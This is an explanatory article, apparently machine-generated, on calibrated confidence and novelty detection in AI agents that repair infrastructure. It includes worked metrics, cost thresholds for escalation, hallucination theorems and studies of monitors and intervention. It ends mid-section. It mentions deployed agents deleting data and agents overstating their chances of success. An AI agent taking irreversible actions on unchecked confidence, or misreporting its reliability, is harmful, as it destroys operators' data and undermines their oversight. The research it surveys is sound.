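# Calibrated uncertainty in AI agents that operate infrastructure, and whether they can recognise unfamiliar situations

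## What agents on infrastructure do, and what a confidence report means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling a software tool, reading the result, and choosing the next call. Cloud companies now sell agents that diagnose and repair failing computer systems, and researchers are testing others on power networks. A confident mistake in this work can take a service down or destroy data, so it matters whether the confidence an agent reports matches how often it is right. It also matters whether the agent can recognise a situation unlike anything in its training data, because a good record on familiar incidents may not predict how well it will perform there.

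Suppose an alarm fires at three in the morning because about half of the requests to an online shop's order database are failing. Two copies of the database run on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a group of machines. Each copy keeps its data on its own storage volume, a network disk rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent on call reads the logs, which show one copy crashing whenever it opens a certain file, and the metrics, which show the other copy running. It concludes that the data on the crashing copy's volume is corrupt. It proposes to delete that volume, let Kubernetes create an empty one, and let the database refill it from the other copy. It gives this plan a confidence of 0.9.

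This is a good, ordinary repair if the other copy is complete. But if that copy stopped receiving updates last week, the plan deletes a week of orders. Deployed agents have made deletions of this kind.

### The loop, the tools and the permissions

The shop is invented, but real investigations start in much the same way. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an Amazon team whose agent had read-only access to the team's accounts. The agent received an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning and posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched an on-call version in October 2026. According to *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it handles thousands of production alerts a day.

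Underneath, such an agent is a loop around a language model. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write turn $i$ of the loop with an action $A_i$, an observation $O_i$ and a state $E_i$:

$$A_i \sim P_{\pi,\mathcal{T}}(\cdot \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}), \qquad O_i \sim P(\cdot \mid A_i, E_i), \qquad E_i = h(E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}, A_i)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, $\mathcal{T}$ is its set of tools, and $h$ is a fixed rule that updates the state. The state consists of the log of everything that has happened so far, which the agent can read in full, and the actual condition of the system, which it sees only through tool calls. The trajectory is the full sequence of actions, observations and states. In the shop, the agent cannot see directly whether the second copy is complete. After observing that the copy is running, it may infer that the copy has all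 the orders, but it has to run a query to check.

The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats each decision as a query, a test, an action, an escalation to a person, or a stop. It defines the root cause as the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on. In its example, a payment service's new release keeps objects in a cache without limit. Memory fills, calls slow down, and customers' retries add traffic until the alarm fires. Restarting the program reduces the delay for a while, but only going back to the old release removes the cause.

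Systems differ widely in how much of the loop they run without a person. Zhao and colleagues audited what 22 published systems did in their evaluations. Fourteen gave advice that a person then carried out, six chose their own queries but could only read, and two could make changes, both within a restricted set of actions. Commercial products let customers switch on more autonomy. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a guide to its Azure SRE Agent, gives the sequence as diagnose, identify an action, check permissions, execute or propose, and verify. Read-only commands run immediately. Write commands wait for approval when the agent is in "Review" mode, and the agent never runs delete commands.

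Approval and permission are separate controls. Microsoft's *Run modes* explains that the mode determines whether the agent should ask first, and permissions determine whether it can reach the resource. Since August 25, 2026, AWS customers have been able to let the AWS DevOps Agent carry out operations they explicitly request. According to AWS's *What's new*, reading is on by default and making changes is off. For customers who turn changes on, AWS supplies a ready-made permission policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), which allows every kind of action except those in nine families of identity and account services. The policy allows the agent to delete a storage volume, so protection against that has to come from the operator's approval and the agent's other guardrails.

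### What an operator can undo

Permissions of this kind sort actions by which service they touch. To judge how serious a confident mistake is, it is more useful to sort actions by whether their effects can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's actions into those that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file; reversible ones, which a second action can undo exactly; and irreversible ones, for which no remedy exists or the remedy is too burdensome. It also distinguishes the world from the agent's working context. An operator can always roll the context back by cutting text out of the log, so a wrong diagnosis does little harm until somebody acts on it.

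Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, call a change reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the party acting already has the power to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state in between. The existence of a refund or a delete button is not enough to make a change reversible.

In the shop, the answer depends on settings that somebody chose before the alarm. The agent would delete the volume by deleting the database's claim on it. Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes* describes two policies for what happens next. "Retain" keeps the disk and its data, while "Delete", the default for volumes that Kubernetes creates on demand, removes the underlying disk too. Kubernetes delays the deletion while a pod (a running unit of the program) still uses the claim, but an agent trying to complete the repair would remove the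 pod as well.

AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* warns that the data is then gone unless someone took a snapshot first or the volume matches a Recycle Bin retention rule. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced the second option, which lets customers recover a deleted volume, with its tags, permissions and encryption status, within a period they set beforehand. Whether the same command can be undone therefore varies between accounts, and nothing in the command itself shows whether it can.

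People disagree about these classes too. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on a five-step scale from R0, which is read-only, to R4, which includes disclosure to outsiders and any call the classifier does not recognise. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. When Sufi re-rated 148 of the tools with an AI assistant, only 75 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more severe. A review by one co-author using AI suggestions is weak evidence about the labels, but it suggests that people can misjudge whether an action can be undone.

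Irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do. In Somarouthu's team, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls were reads. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents of Anthropic's customers and found that 0.8% looked irreversible, as classified by Anthropic's own model, Claude. That is still about 8,000 calls, and an operator can learn little about any of them from an average over all calls. A good confidence report would help most on these irreversible calls.

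### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that an agent, or a program watching it, gives as the probability that something is right. In the shop, 0.9 might refer to the diagnosis (the volume is corrupt), the repair (requests will succeed again), or the absence of harm (no orders will be lost). These probabilities can differ greatly. In one of Microsoft's illustrations for its agent, memory use on a web service climbs to 94%, the agent recommends a restart because a restart worked last time, and memory use falls to 42%. High confidence that a restart would lower memory use was justified, but high confidence in having found the root cause, as Zhao and colleagues define it, would not have been, since nobody learned why memory use was climbing.

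Once it is clear what the number refers to, calibration has an exact definition. Write $c$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The confidence is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that the agent reports.}$$

A calibrated agent is right in nine out of ten of the cases to which it assigns a confidence of 0.9. Calibration is a property of a whole set of cases, so no single incident can confirm or refute a report of 0.9.

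The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence $\bar c_m$ and the share that was right $\bar y_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size $n_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_m - \bar c_m\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

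$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

Take ten invented diagnoses. The agent put 0.9 on five of them and 0.7 on the other five.

| Confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.30$. For the Brier score, each of the four correct diagnoses at 0.9 contributes $0.1^2$, and the wrong one contributes $0.9^2$. The correct diagnosis at 0.7 contributes $0.3^2$, and each of the four wrong ones contributes $0.7^2$. The sum is $0.04 + 0.81 + 0.09 + 1.96 = 2.90$, and dividing by ten gives 0.29.

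A program that ignores the incidents and reports 0.5 every time would be perfectly calibrated here, with an ECE of zero, because five of the ten diagnoses were right. Its Brier score would be 0.25, which is better than the agent's. But its reports wouldn't help an engineer decide which diagnoses to check first. The agent's reports would, because four of the five diagnoses it rated higher were right, compared with one of the five it rated lower.

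The constant forecast lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right cases from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right case has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The agent's ten predictions make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong case. The right case has higher confidence in 16 pairs, equal confidence in eight and lower confidence in one, so the AUROC is $(16 + 4)/25 = 0.80$.

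| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The agent's numbers, with 0.8 written for 0.9 and 0.2 for 0.7 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The last row shows that relabelling can sometimes fix poor calibration, although the result is slightly optimistic because the new labels were chosen using the same ten outcomes that were then scored. Relabelling of this kind can't make the constant forecast distinguish between cases, because it has only one label to change.

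The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), explains the Brier column with a decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term fixed by the overall success rate. The agent's score is $0.13 - 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.29$. For the constant forecast, the penalty and reward are both zero, which leaves 0.25.

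ECE also depends on how one groups the predictions, and Lin and colleagues warn that the choice can change which method scores best. For example, an agent might assign 0.6 confidence to ten diagnoses and get nine right, then assign 0.9 to ten more and get six right. With one group for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.30. With a single group covering everything above 0.5, the average confidence and the share right are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero.

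An operator who wants to act on an agent's reported confidence needs it to have both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination means that the riskier cases get lower confidence. With calibration, the operator can also decide how low the confidence must be before they stop trusting the agent, based on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguity

A confidence of 0.5 can have different causes, and the right response depends on the cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from ambiguity in the task itself.

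The standard way to make this precise imagines many versions $\theta$ of a model, each compatible with the training data, and splits the entropy $H$ (a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is) of their averaged prediction:

$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\bigr] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each version, which is aleatoric. The second measures how much the versions' estimates differ, which is epistemic. Suppose two versions estimate the probability that the shop's volume is corrupt. If both give 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but about 0.71 bits are epistemic.

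In practice an operator has only one model. Lin and colleagues point out that the second term is then always zero, so the formula counts uncertainty from missing knowledge as chance. Researchers therefore use substitutes for a family of models, such as several lightly retrained copies of one model.

The distinction is still useful because the agent should respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether the second copy of the order database is complete is epistemic. A query comparing the newest order in each copy would settle it, so the agent should look further. But if the engineer's instruction was "get the database back, we don't need the old data", "old" could mean last year's orders or everything on the broken volume. No log can resolve that, so the agent should ask the engineer. A confidence of 0.5 alone does not show which kind of uncertainty the agent faces.

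If nobody recorded a metric, the agent cannot recover it by reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system must then request another measurement or report that the evidence does not separate the remaining explanations. Unreliable tools make it harder to tell which uncertainty the agent can reduce, because a garbled reading is random from the agent's perspective, yet running the query again may correct it.

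Deployed agents make both kinds of stop. When Anthropic categorised why its coding agent, Claude Code, halted its own work, 21% of the stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic adds that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and the counts do not show whether it is.

### Four senses of "outside the training distribution"

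More information helps only if something prompts the agent to get it. An obvious prompt would be a sign that the situation is outside the training distribution, the range of data the model learned from. People use "outside the training distribution" to mean at least four different things, and the shop could run into any of them.

The model may lack a fact it needs. A model whose training data ends before November 2025 has no information about recovering deleted AWS volumes, so it would presumably treat a deletion as final even where a retention rule covers the volume. Facts about one company, such as which copy the nightly backup reads from, are probably missing too. Facts that appeared only once in the training data are also a problem. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that a language model calibrated on its training text must invent some facts of this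 type, at a rate no lower than the share of facts that appeared only once.

The text may be unfamiliar. For example, the shop's storage driver might write its errors as long hexadecimal strings in a format private to the vendor. Little in the training data resembles these strings, whatever errors they describe.

Logs can look familiar even when the fault or the system is new. Every line in the shop's logs could be one the model has seen thousands of times, even though no one has documented the cause, or the copies have swapped places since an engineer last updated the labels. Zhao and colleagues list related limits for older, specialised diagnosis models. Some depend on the training faults being representative, and for others it is unclear how to interpret a map of service dependencies that changes after training. A language model is trained on far more text than those models were, but that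 text doesn't describe changes made to the system last night.

The environment may also differ from what the agent was told. For example, its instructions may call a cluster a test copy when it is actually in production. Safeguards can depend on the same label. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and autonomous operation for staging, so a production system mislabelled as staging could lose its approval step.

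These senses concern different quantities. Let $x$ be the text the agent reads and $y$ the true cause. Strange text means that $x$ itself is improbable, and a score built from that improbability can detect it. A new fault described in familiar words leaves $x$ looking ordinary but changes $p(y \mid x)$, the relation between text and cause. The score does not rise, and calibration measured on earlier incidents no longer applies. The text of a question about a missing fact can also be ordinary. A faithful test copy produces the same $x$ as production, so the agent needs another observation, such as the account number or the presence of live customers, to distinguish the two.

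An agent that escalated whenever text looked unfamiliar would also raise false alarms. If a full disk, which is a routine fault, were reported in an unfamiliar format, the agent would wake an engineer unnecessarily. The same agent could then read clean, conventional logs from a cluster labelled "test" and delete the shop's orders without raising a warning.

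## Theory: what calibration and novelty detection can guarantee

An agent that escalates too readily wastes engineers' time, and one that escalates too rarely destroys data. Where to draw the line depends on what each outcome costs. Suppose a wrong action costs $L$, asking an engineer costs $a$, and a right action costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability $c$, acting costs $(1-c)L$ on average, so acting beats asking only when

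$$(1-c)\,L < a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad c > 1 - \frac{a}{L}.$$

Suppose waking the shop's engineer costs 50 dollars and losing a week of orders costs 50,000. The threshold is then 0.999. The agent reported 0.9, so going ahead would cost 5,000 dollars on average, a hundred times the cost of waking the engineer. With a fresh snapshot of the volume, a wrong deletion might cost only 500 dollars in downtime, and the threshold would drop to 0.9.

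Lin and colleagues trace the rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. The rule assumes that the engineer always decides correctly when asked. If the engineer decides wrongly with probability $e$, the expected loss from asking is $a + eL$ and the threshold becomes $1 - e - a/L$. With an error rate of one in a hundred, the threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.989.

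The rule also requires $c$ to be calibrated at the very top of the scale, where the usual metrics are least informative. An agent that reports 0.999 and is right 99% of the time has a calibration gap of only 0.009, which would look excellent in a table of ECEs. But its mistakes cost an average of 500 dollars per action, ten times the price of asking.

### How many trials support 0.999

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 0.1%. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $0.999^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is lower than that, a tester needs this chance to be at most 0.05:

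$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

So it takes about 3,000 trials without a single failure. One failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4,700.

A benchmark of 100 tasks falls far short of this. A perfect score supports a failure rate below 3%, which would justify unsupervised action only where a mistake costs less than about $1,700. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks, ten times the shop's limit, still has a 37% chance of a perfect score.

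Only the trials in which the agent reported 0.999 count as evidence about that report, so even these figures are optimistic. If it was that confident on 30 of the 100 tasks and got all 30 right, the data support only the claim that its failure rate at that confidence is below about 10%. Irreversible actions are even rarer. Anthropic found that they made up 0.8% of its customers' tool calls, and at that rate a log would need about 375,000 calls to contain 3,000 of them.

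The trials must also be independent and come from the same mix of incidents as the real work. A hundred variations on a full disk are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Conformal prediction, which attaches error guarantees to sets of answers, depends on a similar assumption.

Lowering $L$ is much easier. With the snapshot in place, the threshold is 0.9, and 29 clean trials are enough to support it.

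### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated trajectory

Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that multiplying the confidences of a task's steps can give a miscalibrated confidence for the whole task, even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Checking the steps therefore may not make up for having too few whole-task trials.

An agent's task needs two steps to succeed, and one fair coin decides both outcomes. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a report of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product of the reports is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead step one succeeds only on heads and step two only on tails, the reports are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

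What the step reports leave out is the correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes. If the steps succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The coin examples are the cases $\rho = 1$ and $\rho = -1$. Over a longer task the range stays wide. Here are 20 steps that each succeed with probability 0.98:

| How the failures are related | Probability that all 20 steps succeed |
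|---|---|
| No two failures ever fall in the same run | 0.60 |
| Failures are independent | 0.67 |
| All steps fail together or not at all | 0.98 |

Lin and colleagues expect real agents to succeed more often than they would if errors at each step were independent, because an early error tends to cause later ones. Their traces from a household simulation show such a dependence. If the shop's agent mixes up the two copies at the start, the next ten steps are likely to be wrong too. Those later errors occur in a run that has already failed, so fewer runs fail than the product of the step probabilities implies. Overconfidence at each step makes the product too high instead. Over 20 steps, an agent that reports 0.99 for steps that succeed with probability 0.98 gets a product of 0.82, while the true figure under independence is 0.67.

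All of this assumes that no failed step can be repaired, so the task succeeds exactly when every step does. But agents retry. If the agent notices every failed step and gets one more independent attempt at it, each step succeeds with probability 0.9996 and the 20-step task with probability 0.99. If it notices only half of its failures, the task succeeds with probability 0.81. Retrying can't help if the failed step deleted the only complete copy of the orders.

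One can rescue the multiplication by redefining success. Count a step as successful if the task can still succeed after it, and let $q_t$ be the probability that step $t$ succeeds given that all earlier steps did. The probability $R$ that the task succeeds is then exactly

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t,$$

whatever the dependence between steps. Lin and colleagues point out the price. Nobody can observe in the middle of a task whether success is still possible, so estimating the new labels is as hard as the original problem. The data also thin out along the way, since only runs with no failure so far say anything about $q_t$. With 100 runs of the independent agent, about 68 would reach step 20 intact.

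Oh and colleagues list other ways to combine steps, including adding their uncertainties and taking the largest one. If a step's uncertainty is the negative logarithm of its probability, adding is the same as multiplying the probabilities, and taking the largest keeps only the least certain step. For the 20 steps above, adding gives a probability of 0.67, which is correct if steps fail independently, and taking the largest gives 0.98, which is correct if they all fail together. Oh and colleagues require a good trajectory score to be lower on average for runs that succeed. This only concerns ranking, but a cost threshold needs calibrated probabilities. To get those, a tester has to compare whole-task confidence with whole-task outcomes, which still requires the 3,000 trials.

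### Flagging rare novelty

Trials provide little evidence about incidents unlike any in the test set. A novelty detector could send these to an engineer, but when they are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of an agent's next 10,000 actions take place in novel situations, and a detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. The engineer would receive 19 correct alarms and 499 false ones.

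| | Novel | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 499 | 518 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,481 | 9,482 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 518 flags are right, or about one in 27. The detector's AUROC is 0.95 whether novel situations make up 0.2% of the work or half of it, but if they made up half, 95% of the flags would be right. An operator therefore cannot use an AUROC from a balanced test set, where novel and familiar cases are equally common, to predict the number of false alarms. If novel situations make up 0.2% of the work, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% for even half of the flags to be right.

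A detector may be worth using even if most of its flags are false alarms. At 50 dollars each, the 518 flags cost 25,900 dollars. If an engineer's review prevents a 50,000-dollar loss in one of the 19 novel cases, the saving exceeds that cost. This assumes that the engineer reads the 27th flag as carefully as the first, which seems optimistic.

In learning theory, whether a detector with far fewer false alarms is possible depends on what one is willing to assume. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend a result they first published in 2022. They consider a classifier that encounters classes at test time that were absent from its training data. They apply the standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires that, given enough training data, the detector comes close to the best achievable error with high probability,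 for every combination of distributions in an agreed set. They derive a condition that any learnable version of the problem must satisfy, and use it to prove that in several settings no algorithm can meet the PAC standard.

Novelty detection is hard because the learner has examples of familiar cases but none of the cases it should reject. Suppose a new storage fault produces the same log lines as a routine one. Whether to flag those lines depends on how common the new fault is, which the learner can't determine from familiar examples, however many it has.

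Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they give theoretical support for several existing detection methods. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, object that the theory is more pessimistic than practical experience with detectors justifies. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must suffice for every case in the set, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and they provide algorithms for these.

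For example, suppose a disk's normal response times fall anywhere between 0 and 100 milliseconds except in one narrow band, and a new fault produces times inside that band. Enough normal readings will eventually reveal any particular band, but no fixed number is enough for every band, because a band can always be narrow enough to look like a chance gap between readings. The operator can therefore expect the detector to work eventually but can't tell whether it already does.

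These theorems are about classifiers with a known training set, and they apply only loosely to language-model agents. Operators usually cannot inspect the model's training data, so they cannot be sure which situations are familiar to it. Even for these agents, though, a detector's guarantee seems to be only as good as its assumptions about what novel situations will look like.

### Missing facts and the reward for guessing

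Kalai and Vempala's theorem about one-off facts, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), bears on whether we can expect language models to say so when they lack a fact. A hallucination here is a plausible but false statement.

In the theorem, "calibrated" describes how often a model generates statements, whereas the calibration of a confidence report concerns how often the model is right. Kalai and Vempala group together all possible statements to which the model gives the same probability. They call the model calibrated if each group is as common in the model's output as in the source of its training data. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate names to generated samples that fail to match a specified distribution and to confidence that fails to match correctness.

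A model that has never seen someone's birthday and generates each of the 365 dates equally often is calibrated in this sense, even though it is wrong 364 times out of 365. If the same model attached a confidence of 1/365 to each date, its confidence reports would be calibrated too. So the theorem does not rule out an agent that reports its confidence accurately.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, restate the result clearly. Let $g$ be the model's output distribution, $p$ the distribution of the source, $H$ the set of false statements, and $U$ the set of statements absent from the $n$ training examples. If the source contains at most $K$ true statements, then with probability at least $1-\epsilon$

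$$g(H) \;\ge\; p(U) - \text{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{K(n+1)}{\epsilon\,|U|}.$$

The left side is the hallucination rate. $p(U)$ is the missing mass, the probability that the next statement from the source is absent from the training data, and $\text{Mis}$ measures miscalibration. The last term is small if true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. A standard estimate of the missing mass is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, and the rule of thumb about one-off facts comes from this estimate.

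The proof assumes that every training statement is true, that there is no prompt, and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava show how heavily the result depends on the last assumption. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that under these assumptions innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. Neither giving up calibration nor adding training data alone would therefore prevent hallucination in a model that keeps producing new statements.

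The assumption fits some of the questions an agent faces but not others. It is an arbitrary fact which copy of the shop's database the nightly backup reads from, and an agent without that fact can only guess. A diagnosis of tonight's incident is also absent from any training set, but the logs make some diagnoses far more likely than others. The theorem gives no reason to expect the likelier diagnoses to be false.

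Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". They compare generating text with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid, on a test that mixes true statements with random errors in equal parts. Any model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it would generate it with probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of errors. If $V$ is the set of valid statements and $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration, then

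$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{judging error} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

A model can do little better than chance at judging whether a birthday it has never seen is correct. Its judging error is near one half, and the lower bound on its generation error is near one. For such arbitrary facts, the error rate is again at least about the share of facts that appeared only once in training. With 100 million training examples, 364 wrong dates for each right one, and 20% of facts appearing only once, the full formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model.

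Kalai and colleagues stress that this applies to base models, which have had only the initial training to predict text. A system that answers questions using a lookup table and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. It isn't calibrated in the generative sense, but they see no reason why a finished assistant should be.

Computability theory provides a separate argument that hallucinations are inevitable, since it implies that any model must err on some inputs if there are infinitely many possible inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this and proves that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of meeting such an input arbitrarily small. It does not establish that anyone can obtain such data.

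Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists in finished models, though it isn't inevitable, because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring, including SWE-bench, where a model must fix real software and is graded on whether its patch passes the tests.

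They propose subtracting $k$ points for a wrong answer and stating this penalty in the question. Answering then has an expected score of $c - k(1-c)$, which is positive when $c > k/(1+k)$. This is the operator's cost rule, measured in points. A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 0.9. A benchmark would have to subtract 999 points for each mistake to match the shop's threshold of 0.999, so a model tuned on ordinary benchmarks has learned under very different incentives.

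The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested announced penalties for wrong answers on four models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero on 4,326 factual questions, so each would have done better by never answering.

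The same experiment supports the claim about incentives. Each model made fewer errors when it answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed, but every model lost points under ordinary scoring, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When errors carried a one-point penalty, abstaining raised GPT-5's score on the same answers from 0.05 to 0.28. Training can apparently help too. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a small model learned to match leading models in calibration, though not in accuracy.

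### When stepping in helps

So far the decision to call an engineer has depended on the probability of failure. But a call is worth making only if the engineer can change the outcome. Suppose the shop's agent is 80% likely to fail on both Monday and Tuesday night. On Monday it can't tell whether the second copy is complete, and the call is worth making because an engineer could check in a minute. On Tuesday it has already deleted the only complete copy, so the call isn't worth making.

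Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, call the relevant quantity the advantage of an intervention. For an intervention $i$ after a history $h$, with $U$ the value of the eventual outcome minus costs, it is

$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do } i,\, h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue},\, h].$$

The cost threshold is a special case in which the value of asking is the same every time, so the advantage of asking rises steadily with the risk of failure. Once the engineer's ability to help varies between cases, no threshold on risk can be right for both Monday and Tuesday. Recalibrating the risk score doesn't help, because it changes the scores but not the order in which they rank the cases.

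Zhang and colleagues replayed agents' runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibration cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 and left the quality of the decisions unchanged. When the researchers trained the same predictor on the results of handing over instead of on failure, the average loss relative to the best choice fell from 0.513 to 0.094.

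Those replays used an idealised expert, but the gain persisted in a live test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the expert. A controller trained on intervention outcomes handed over to the expert less often than one that reacted to risk (35% of tasks against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). The agents were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the gains were slight on two reasoning benchmarks.

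Stepping in can also do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a monitor that predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When it interrupted agents that seemed to be failing, one model's success rate on a question-answering benchmark fell by about 26 percentage points. If a share $p$ of tasks would fail without the monitor, and interruptions rescue a share $r$ of those but derail a share $d$ of the tasks that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by

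$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d, \qquad \text{which is positive only if} \qquad p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In a pilot on ALFWorld, the rescue rate $r$ was about 0.12 and the derailment rate $d$ about 0.56, so the monitor could help only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and its success rate rose slightly with the monitor. The condition is much harder to meet for a good agent. One that succeeds on nine tasks in ten benefits only if the derailment rate is less than a ninth of the rescue rate. The pilot's interventions were crude, either undoing the last action or adding a warning. An engineer who reads the logs before intervening should derail far fewer runs.

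The step at which one intervenes also matters. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) took 1,864 runs by two open-weight agents, intervened separately at every step before the last in four different ways, and let each of the roughly 82,000 variants play out. Uncertainty scores identified failing runs moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but were close to useless for finding the step where intervening would help most. For one type of intervention, the best score's ranking of the steps typically had a correlation of only 0.15 with the measured benefit of intervening at each. A monitor trained on the measured benefits, with a limit on how many successful runs it could disturb, raised results by 7.8 points on average.

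Newer models are better at judging when uncertainty calls for intervention, but they are still not reliable. *Ask, Relax, or Act* (2026) tested models on matched pairs of requests, one where the model should act despite some visible uncertainty and one where it should intervene first. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 93% of requests and on both requests in 86% of pairs.

When an action is irreversible, stepping in also has a deadline. A 50-dollar call to the engineer can save the shop's orders only until the agent deletes the volume. A monitor that raises its risk estimate to 0.99 one step after the deletion may be perfectly calibrated, but the engineer can no longer recover the orders.

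## Experiments that ask agents how likely they are to succeed

The cost rule requires a probability, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the agent. There was some reason to expect useful answers, because Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large language models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly. An agent repairing a database faces a harder prediction, because the outcome depends on dozens of its own future actions. Experiments since late 2025 have mostly found that agents overestimate their chances of success, often by a lot.

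### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested three leading models in February 2026 for their paper *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. For each task, one agent wrote a patch and the benchmark's tests determined whether it worked. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the probability of success.

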